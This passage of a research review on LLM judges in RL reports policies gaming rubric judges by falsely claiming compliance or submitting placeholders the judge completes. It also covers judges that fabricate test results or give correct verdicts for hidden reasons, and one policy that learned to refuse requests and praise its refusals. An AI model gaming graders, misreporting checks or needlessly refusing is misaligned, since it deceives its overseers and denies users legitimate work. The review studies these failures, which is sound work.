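A revised prompt has worked in at least one similar case. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained policies on science questions with Qwen3-32B as the judge, which checked each answer against a rubric. One policy's answers increasingly claimed to meet the criteria without supplying the required content. When the task was to derive a result in statistical physics, its answer stated that the derivation was complete, factual and at least 7,000 words long. The judge gave this answer a perfect 1.0, but gave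 0.648 to an answer from another policy that actually worked on the derivation.

After 600 steps, a search for self-descriptive phrases flagged 75.2% of the first policy's answers. The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged answers with an instruction not to give credit for claims of correctness or compliance alone. The policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

This judge could therefore recognize the problem once it was told what to look for, whereas gpt-oss-120b could not. The deceptions also differed. A judge can easily check a claim to have written a derivation against the answer, but an invented rule gives it an apparent reason to approve an answer with no content.

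The test of the new instruction was also easier, because the researchers applied it to answers that the policy had learned to write for the old prompt. A policy trained under the new prompt might learn a different exploit. The prompt in the gpt-oss-120b experiments already contained a warning based on exploits the researchers had seen in preliminary runs, and the policy still learned to get past it.

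The policy's earlier training may have contributed. Before reinforcement learning, it had imitated answers from a larger model that could see the rubric, which might have made remarks about the rubric more common. That would have raised the pattern's exposure, the measure that Lyu and colleagues used to predict exploits. A second policy instead learned from the larger model's feedback on the policy's own writing, and the search flagged only 1.7% of its answers after the same number of steps. Regrading lowered its score only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.889.

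The reward also affects how often a model praises its own answers. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) counted how many answers to 541 test prompts ended with a summary or self-assessment. There were 10 before training and 133 after training with one rubric-based reward, and 56 of the 133 explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions. Training with judges that could use tools to check the answer led to 15 to 23. But another rubric-based reward led to only 17, so the low numbers may not be due to the tools.

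### A judge that supplies the missing answer

A policy can exploit a judge's ability to generate text. *Debate as Reward* (2026) describes a policy whose task was to propose scientific ideas. The judge compared each proposal with the abstract of a real paper. The policy learned to submit empty placeholders instead of an explanation and answer. The judge filled in the missing idea itself, found that it matched the abstract, and gave the policy full reward.

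The average reward stayed near zero for the first six passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 1.0 by the eleventh. The researchers found the exploit by reading answers that had received full reward, and fixed it by changing the judge. They describe the risk as specific to generative reward models, because a policy can leave the task for the judge to complete.

A critique from such a judge could describe an idea accurately and in detail. An auditor would discover the problem only by checking whether the policy's answer contains that idea.

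### Checking and text that looks like checking

Long reasoning is useful to an auditor only if the judge checked the answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this with programming problems and visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. A stronger model proposed an answer, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Hidden tests or the exact solution showed whether the judge was right.

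The researchers had Claude Opus review the judges' reasoning and sort it into four types:

- Checking: the judge does its own work, such as tracing the code on an input or working out the rule from the examples.
- Shortcut: the judge repeats what other models said, or follows their agreement, without doing that work.
- Accepting the answer's framing: the judge adopts the proposed rule or approach and checks the answer against that instead of against the problem.
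- Rationalization: the judge constructs a plausible argument for a wrong verdict.

When judges accepted wrong answers to the visual puzzles, their reasoning showed that they had accepted the answer's framing in 89% to 100% of cases. On programming problems, the two weaker judges took shortcuts in 92% to 100% of their wrong acceptances.

A judge can look thorough while accepting a false framing. In one puzzle, the proposer claimed that the solution consisted of four copies of the input grid, some of them flipped. The judge confirmed this row by row and accepted the answer, which had 165 wrong cells. The proposer's rule failed on one of the puzzle's own examples, but the judge never tested it there. GPT-4.1 made the same kind of mistake with the video script when it carefully checked the answer against requirements that came from the answer.

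The reasoning can also describe a check that the judge did not carry out. In one programming problem, a critic correctly warned that the proposed code failed when the input was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, wrote a table of test results in which the code handled zero as a special case, although the code contained no such case. The judge accepted the wrong answer with 99% confidence.

A single AI reviewer found rationalization in 67% to 100% of its reviews of cases where judges rejected correct answers. The rate is high partly because almost any argument for a wrong verdict fits the definition. The label also doesn't establish that the reasoning was unfaithful, since a judge might infer a slightly wrong rule, follow it honestly and reject a correct answer. No human checked the classifications, so large differences between judges are more reliable than the exact percentages.

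### When an opposing critic helped

Elasky and colleagues also tested whether a second strong model could help the judge. In the comparison condition, the proposer gave an answer and defended it. In the debate condition, a critic also examined the answer and could agree or disagree with it.

The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. It also shows how often the judge's reasoning contained real checking when its verdict was right.

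| Proposer and critic; judge | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Checking without critic | Checking with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B; Qwen3.5-35B (code) | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro; Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6; Claude Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B; gpt-oss-20B (code) | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B; Qwen3-4B (code) | -0.2 | 67% | 53% |

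The critic helped in the first three pairings, mainly by reducing how often judges accepted wrong answers. For example, cases where Gemini 3 Flash accepted a wrong answer fell from 18.3% to 8.3% of all its verdicts. Accepting a wrong answer is the more important error in reinforcement learning because it rewards the flaw in that answer.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's objections instead of summarizing them. Both conditions held in the first three pairings and failed in the other two, so the study can't show how much each one matters. Because there were only five pairings, the researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis.

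Some of the benefit of debate came from the comparison judge being weak. A simpler prompt improved the verdicts Qwen3.5-35B gave without a critic and cut the benefit from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Replacing Qwen3.5-35B with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, while keeping the original prompt, cut the benefit to 3.3 points.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds of argument rarely changed the verdicts in the three successful pairings, so a developer could get most of the improvement from a single independent review. Across the five pairings, however, critics endorsed a wrong answer in 7% to 20% of cases and objected to a correct one in 1% to 11%.

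These experiments measured the accuracy of verdicts but did not train a policy on them, so the proposers had not spent hundreds of steps learning what the judge would accept. A critic might have pointed out that no user asked for the headings in the video script, but a policy trained against both the judge and the critic could also learn to write answers that deceive the critic.

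## Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons, and training judges on their reasons

Developers usually train judges on verdict labels alone. In the earlier example of a user who froze during a presentation, a judge that prefers the sympathetic reply because of its bullet points gets the same reward as one that prefers it because of its empathy.

In February 2026, two research groups proposed rewarding judges for their reasons as well as their verdicts. Judges trained this way write more specific critiques and usually give more accurate verdicts, but nobody has shown that the critiques give the real reasons for the verdicts.

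### Why verdict labels reward bad reasons

A comparison has only two possible verdicts, so a judge that chooses at random is right half the time. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare judges' critiques with critiques written by people. The critiques were flawed for 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's own correct verdicts, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.2% of a small specialized judge's. By contrast, right answers with flawed reasoning were extremely rare on math problems.

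In one example, an AI judge compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge wrote that both were factually correct and chose Answer A for its structure. The human reviewer also preferred A, but did so because B contained errors, such as blaming the revolution mainly on Louis XVI's weakness.

When the reward depends only on the verdict, GRPO reinforces a correct verdict reached for a bad reason as much as one reached for a good reason. Suppose a judge in training writes eight critiques of the same pair, and six choose the better answer, three for its accuracy and three for its layout. All six have an advantage of 0.54, so the update reinforces both kinds of reasoning equally. If all eight choose the better answer, the judge learns nothing from the pair, however poor some of its reasons are.

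### Spurious correctness

Lai and colleagues measure this problem with spurious correctness, the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose stated reasons do not match a reference critique. They use Gemini 3 Pro to identify the decisive points in the reference, such as a factual error or an ignored instruction, and to check whether the judge's critique includes them. A critique fails if it misses those points or contains only a vague claim that one answer is more detailed.

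Researchers tested judges on three benchmarks, including HelpSteer3, in which human reviewers compared answers and explained their choices. RRM-32B, a specialized judge with 32 billion parameters, gave the correct verdict on 74.7% of HelpSteer3 pairs, but 59.0% of those correct verdicts had mismatched reasons. It therefore gave a correct verdict with matching reasons on only 30.6% of pairs, or 0.747 × (1 − 0.590).

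Qwen3-14B, a smaller general-purpose model, was about equally accurate but gave matching reasons much more often.

| Benchmark | Judge | Correct verdicts | Spurious correctness | Right on both counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| HelpSteer3 | Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| RewardBench 2 | RRM-32B | 88.5% | 36.7% | 56.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | Qwen3-14B | 87.9% | 20.1% | 70.2% |
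| PPE-Preference | RRM-32B | 65.1% | 62.4% | 24.5% |
| PPE-Preference | Qwen3-14B | 65.2% | 36.9% | 41.1% |

### Does it predict what happens to a policy?

Lai and colleagues then used each judge to train a copy of the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The judge compared each of the policy's answers with one from another model, and the policy earned +1 if the judge preferred its answer and −1 otherwise. Reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside benchmarks, while the scores of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Answers much longer than the comparison answer automatically lost, so growing length alone probably doesn't explain the collapse.

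The researchers conclude that high spurious correctness directly causes this kind of decline. But the two judges also differ in size and training, either of which could have affected the result. The policy's training used only RRM-32B's verdicts, so the critiques can't have harmed the policy directly. A more plausible explanation is that one flaw caused both the spurious correctness and the decline. A judge that relies on layout can do well on a benchmark where the better answers are also better laid out, then fail when a policy learns to produce good layout without good content.

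Lai and colleagues also compared several judges' benchmark results with the average performance of the policies trained with those judges. The share of verdicts that were correct and had correct reasons correlated with policy performance at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark. Verdict accuracy alone correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38.

These correlations appear to cover only seven judges, and RRM-32B strongly affects them. Without it, the correlations recalculated from the published scores are 0.81 to 0.92 for correct verdicts with matching reasons and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy alone. The first measure still predicts better, but the gap is much smaller. The other six judges are two Qwen3 models and two retrained versions of each, so they are not independent cases.

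One of those six also goes against the causal claim. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone raised its spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 from 40.0% to 46.9%, yet the policy trained with it did slightly better than the one trained with the original model (59.4 compared with 59.1). The correlation supports using spurious correctness as a warning sign but does not show that mismatched reasons cause policies to fail.

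### Rationale consistency

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the other February study, compares judges' reasons with people's in more detail. It uses "deceptive alignment" to mean only that a judge gives right answers for wrong reasons. The phrase usually describes a model that behaves well in training to hide different goals.

The researchers took 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3 and had GPT-5 split the human reviewers' explanations into three to seven reasons per comparison. Each judge lists five reasons, most important first, and then gives its verdict. Another model matches the judge's reasons with the human ones, using each reason at most once, and scores every match from 0 to 1. Rationale consistency is the total score divided by the number of human reasons, averaged over all comparisons.

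In one example, a user wanted ads of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress. The human reviewers preferred Response B and gave four reasons:

- Response A never names the product.
- Response A uses hashtags.
- Response A exceeds the limit.
- Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. o3-mini's listed reasons were that B had a heading reading "Under 100 Characters", used emoji and labeled its options clearly. None of these matched a human reason, so it scored 0%. o3 identified the missing name, the broken limit and the missing idea, and scored 75%. Across the benchmark the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency.

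The scores changed little when a different model did the matching, and the judges ranked in a similar order on a separate set of 207 creative-writing pairs. But rationale consistency does not measure what decided a verdict. One of the four human reasons in the example is a flaw in B, the answer everyone preferred. A judge earns credit for noticing that flaw even though it can't be why the judge chose B.

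### Two ways to reward reasons

Lai and colleagues gave the judge a reward of 1 if its verdict was correct and its critique matched the reference, and 0 otherwise. They used gpt-oss-120b as the checker during training because running Gemini 3 Pro so many times would have cost too much.

Wang and colleagues use a graded reward called average precision, which is higher when matching reasons come early in the judge's list. At each matching reason, they calculate the share of reasons listed so far that match. They add up these shares and divide by the number of human reasons. With four human reasons:

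- Matches at ranks 1 and 3 give (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42.
- Matches at ranks 4 and 5 give (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.16.

They then multiply the result by 1 if the verdict is correct and by 0 if it is wrong.

This reward lets a judge learn from pairs it always judges correctly. If four of eight critiques score 0.42 and the other four score 0.16, GRPO gives the first four an advantage of 0.94 and the others −0.94. With a reward based on labels alone, all eight would have an advantage of zero.

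The judge needs to be rewarded for both its verdict and its reasons. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *RightDiff* that multiplying the two rewards worked better than adding them, because adding them let the judge earn credit for plausible comments that led to a wrong verdict.

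Judges can also exploit a reward for reasons by listing extra ones. Extra reasons at the end of a list never lower average precision, and Wang and colleagues set no limit on the list's length during training. Chen and colleagues count only as many of the judge's statements as there are points in the reference. Their judge listed an average of 3.3 differences per pair with this limit and 8.1 without it.

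Human explanations are expensive to collect, so some researchers train a second model as a substitute for human annotators. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, this model predicts the reward that a comparison with a human critique would have produced. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to list the points that a good critique should cover. They train it on 12,000 pairs with human critiques, then apply it to 48,000 pairs that have only labels. The resulting judges were more accurate than those trained on verdicts alone, but their stated reasons depend on another model's prediction of what a person would have said.

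### Effects on judges

The table shows results on HelpSteer3 before training, after training on verdicts alone, and after training on verdicts and reasons. Chen and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark with their own references, and their judge had already learned from sample critiques, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Judge | Measure | Before | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
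|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, 8B | Accuracy | 72.9% | 72.9% | 73.1% |
| Lai and colleagues, 8B | Spurious correctness | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |
| Lai and colleagues, 14B | Accuracy | 74.1% | 75.5% | 76.3% |
| Lai and colleagues, 14B | Spurious correctness | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, 8B | Accuracy | 74.5% | 75.1% | 77.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, 8B | Spurious correctness | 10.8% | 22.5% | 4.6% |

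Rewarding judges for their reasons lowered spurious correctness in all three cases. Training on verdicts alone raised it in two cases and barely changed it in the third, so training this way does not always make reasons worse.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with their own measure, rationale consistency. On HelpSteer3, it was 0.25 before training, 0.21 after training on verdicts alone, and 0.37 after training that also rewarded reasons. They suggest that a judge trained on labels stops checking carefully because it can get about the same reward by relying on easier cues. The improvement from rewarding reasons carried over only weakly to creative writing, where the score rose from 0.24 to 0.25, while training on verdicts alone lowered it to 0.17.

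Before training, 18% of the judge's stated reasons praised one answer without comparing it with the other. This share rose to 62% after training on verdicts alone and fell to 0.05% after training on verdicts and reasons. Part of that fall is to be expected, because GPT-5, which prepared the human reasons for training, was told to keep only specific criticisms and discard vague or neutral remarks. A judge that learned to imitate such reasons would stop writing general praise even if it still reached its verdicts in the same way.

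Verdicts also became more accurate. Wang and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter judge averaged 82.9% accuracy across two other benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, compared with 76.8% for the version trained on verdicts alone. For a 30-billion-parameter judge, the figures were 84.6% and 80.3%.

### Effects on policies

Lai and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B policy with each of their judges and tested each policy on eight benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks contain problems whose answers a program can check, such as math and coding problems. AI models grade the other three. The table gives separate averages for the two groups, calculated from the published scores.

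| Judge that trained the policy | Five checkable benchmarks | Three AI-graded benchmarks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 57.8 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.2 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, verdicts only | 53.7 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, verdicts and reasons | 55.4 | 66.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.0 | 64.4 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdicts only | 55.8 | 65.2 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdicts and reasons | 57.0 | 69.5 | 61.7 |

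At both sizes, the judge trained on reasons produced a better policy than the judge trained on verdicts alone, in both groups of benchmarks. The two 8-billion-parameter judges differed in accuracy by at most 0.6 points on the three judge benchmarks, so training on reasons seems to have improved verdicts on the policy's answers in a way that accuracy on those benchmarks did not capture.

All the improvement over the starting policy came from the AI-graded benchmarks, though. On the checkable ones, every policy did worse after training, and the decline was smallest with the untrained Qwen3-8B judge.

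The policy results from Wang and colleagues have a similar limitation. They trained two policies for 90 steps, one with a judge trained on reasons and the other with a judge trained on verdicts alone, and tested both on the AI-graded Arena-Hard-V2. In creative writing, the first policy scored 69.1% and the second 62.0%. On hard prompts, they scored 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

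The creative-writing gain is too large to be noise, but Liu and colleagues' policy scored about 90% on the same benchmark after learning to refuse requests and praise its own refusals. That policy took hundreds of steps to learn this, so a 90-step run can't show whether rewarding a judge's reasons prevents exploitation later in training. Human ratings of the answers would be better evidence that the writing improved.

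### Sound reasons that did not decide the verdict

Measures of spurious correctness and rationale consistency both compare a judge's stated reasons with a reference. This comparison tests whether the reasons are sound, but not whether they are the real reasons for the verdict. A judge could learn to write the expected reasons while deciding on other grounds.

Suppose a judge always prefers the reply with bullet points but has learned to write about empathy. The more empathetic reply is the correct choice in all 100 training pairs, and in 80 of them it also has the bullet points. On those 80, the judge gives the right verdict and the expected reason, so it gets full reward. On the other 20, its verdict is wrong and it gets no reward, just as it would if trained on labels alone. The reward for reasons therefore does nothing more to correct the judge's preference for bullet points, which its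 critiques now hide.

These rewards can penalize honesty. Suppose there are four human reasons and a judge lists two that match, at ranks 1 and 2. Its average precision is 0.50. If length also influenced the judge and it truthfully listed "Response A is longer" first, the matches would move to ranks 2 and 3, and the score would drop to 0.29. Under Lai and colleagues' reward, a critique that named only length would earn nothing, even if the verdict were correct and length had decided it. Developers want to discourage choosing by length, but a judge can avoid the penalty by leaving length out of its critique while still choosing by it.

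In the experiment that rewarded only reasons, the judge learned to write matching reasons but then gave verdicts that contradicted them. Rewarding correct verdicts as well removes the visible contradiction, but it does not ensure that the reasons produce the verdict.

However, some evidence suggests that training on reasons can change how a judge reaches its verdicts. In both February methods, the judge writes its reasons before its verdict, so the reasons can influence the verdict. On JudgeBench, which tests difficult reasoning, the 14-billion-parameter judge from Wang and colleagues scored 79.1% after training on reasons and 70.0% after training on verdicts alone. Accuracy would probably not have improved so much if training had only made the critiques sound better. The judge may have learned to check things it had previously skipped, and those checks may have changed some verdicts. But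 a judge can still decide some pairs by checking facts and others by length, and write equally good critiques for both.

Chen and colleagues tried to keep invented justifications out of their training examples. A larger model first listed the differences between two answers and marked which ones mattered. It then wrote the evaluation criteria without seeing the answers, so it could not tailor them to the full text of an answer it preferred. The finished judge, however, sees both answers throughout and writes the differences, criteria and verdict in one pass, so an early preference can influence all of them.

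### Who decides which reasons are right

In Lai and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference critiques, checked whether judges' critiques matched them, and was also one of the judges. It had the lowest rate of spurious correctness on every benchmark, with 5.6% on HelpSteer3, 1.7% on RewardBench 2 and 1.6% on PPE-Preference. The lowest rates among judges outside the Gemini family were 11.7%, 3.4% and 6.9%, respectively.

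Some of Gemini 3 Pro's lead may come from being scored against references it wrote itself, though it is a strong judge and also did well against the human reasons collected by Wang and colleagues. For HelpSteer3, it based the references on human reviews. The other two benchmarks had only labels, so it was given the correct verdict and wrote an argument for it. Those arguments are justifications written after the fact, and they may not give the human labelers' actual reasons.

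The researchers compared Gemini 3 Pro's matching decisions with people's on 53 HelpSteer3 critiques by Qwen3-14B and found close agreement (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). This supports the matching step for Qwen3-14B, but it does not test the references on the other two benchmarks or whether Gemini 3 Pro accepts too many matches for critiques that resemble its own.

The measured rate also depends on the reference and the checker. Lai and colleagues found mismatched reasons in 12.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, while *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found flawed critiques in 26.1% on the same dataset's validation set. Such rates are more useful for comparing judges under one procedure than for estimating how often judges are right for the wrong reasons.

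Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, object to matching critiques against references at all, because a critique can give valid reasons that the reference lacks. Their method instead checks whether a critique's claims are true, whether it covers the important issues, and whether its assessments support the verdict. In one example, two responses say how long light takes to travel 7.15 trillion meters. Response A correctly says about 6.62 hours, while Response B makes a conversion error and says about five minutes. Two critiques chose A. The one that identified the error scored 0.98, while the other, which called five minutes "factually correct" and preferred A mainly for its presentation, scored 0.49.

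This avoids depending on a single reference, but it still relies on AI models to pick out the important issues and check the claims. It still measures soundness and consistency, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses do not show that critiques reflect how the judge decided.

### A cue test for retrained judges

A cue-swap test could show whether training on reasons changes how a judge decides or only what it writes. Researchers would run the same swaps on three versions of one judge: the original, one trained on verdicts alone, and one trained on verdicts and reasons. The swaps would include cues that a policy can produce, such as bullet points, extra length or a confident tone.

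The table uses invented numbers to show how to interpret possible results. The original judge changes 30 of 100 verdicts because of the cue, and its critiques name the cue as a reason in 10 of those 30 cases.

| After training on reasons | Verdicts changed by the cue | Critiques that name the cue | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better decisions | 5 | 2 | The judge relies less on the cue |
| More candid critiques | 30 | 27 | The cue still matters, but auditors can see it |
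| Better-sounding critiques only | 30 | 0 | The judge has learned to hide the cue's influence |

Spurious correctness could fall as much in the third case as in the first. Researchers need the version trained on verdicts alone because any further training might change how a judge responds to cues. They could also add the meaningless badge that Tapwal and colleagues used, since no reference critique would mention it.

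A limited search found no such test on a judge trained on its reasons. The closest is an experiment by Sun and colleagues, who reversed the order of the answers for several judges, including Lai and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter judge. That judge gave the same verdict in both orders on 72.2% of pairs, compared with 67.9% for Qwen3-8B, the model it was trained from. The improvement is small, and it may not come from the reward for reasons, since Sun and colleagues did not test the version trained on verdicts alone. They also did not check whether the critiques mentioned the order, and a policy can't control the order anyway.

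Sun and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence from their own training experiment. They added pairs of critiques to a Llama judge's training data. Both critiques in each pair reached the correct verdict, and the judge was trained to prefer the better one. The share of RM-Bench comparisons it judged correctly in both orders rose from 46.7% to 52.9%. The added pairs did not teach the judge which verdict was right, so learning to write better reasons seems to have affected its verdicts. Some of the gain may have come from having more training data.

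In another test, they edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, then checked whether the critique changed with it. Their Qwen judge repeated a claim that the edit had made false in 7.3% of cases, down from 30.5% before training. The critiques were more responsive to the answers after training, but the test did not establish whether the verdicts depended on the same evidence. The edits also changed only features that should matter, so the test could not reveal a hidden preference for irrelevant features.

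Developers can also train a judge to ignore a cue. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* describes adding such cues to pairs of answers and rewarding the judge for still choosing the better answer. If this works, the cue no longer affects the verdict, so the critique doesn't need to mention it. But the reinforcement learning stage rewards only the verdict and covers only the biases the developers thought to include. A judge trained this way could still favor some other feature and leave it out of its critiques.
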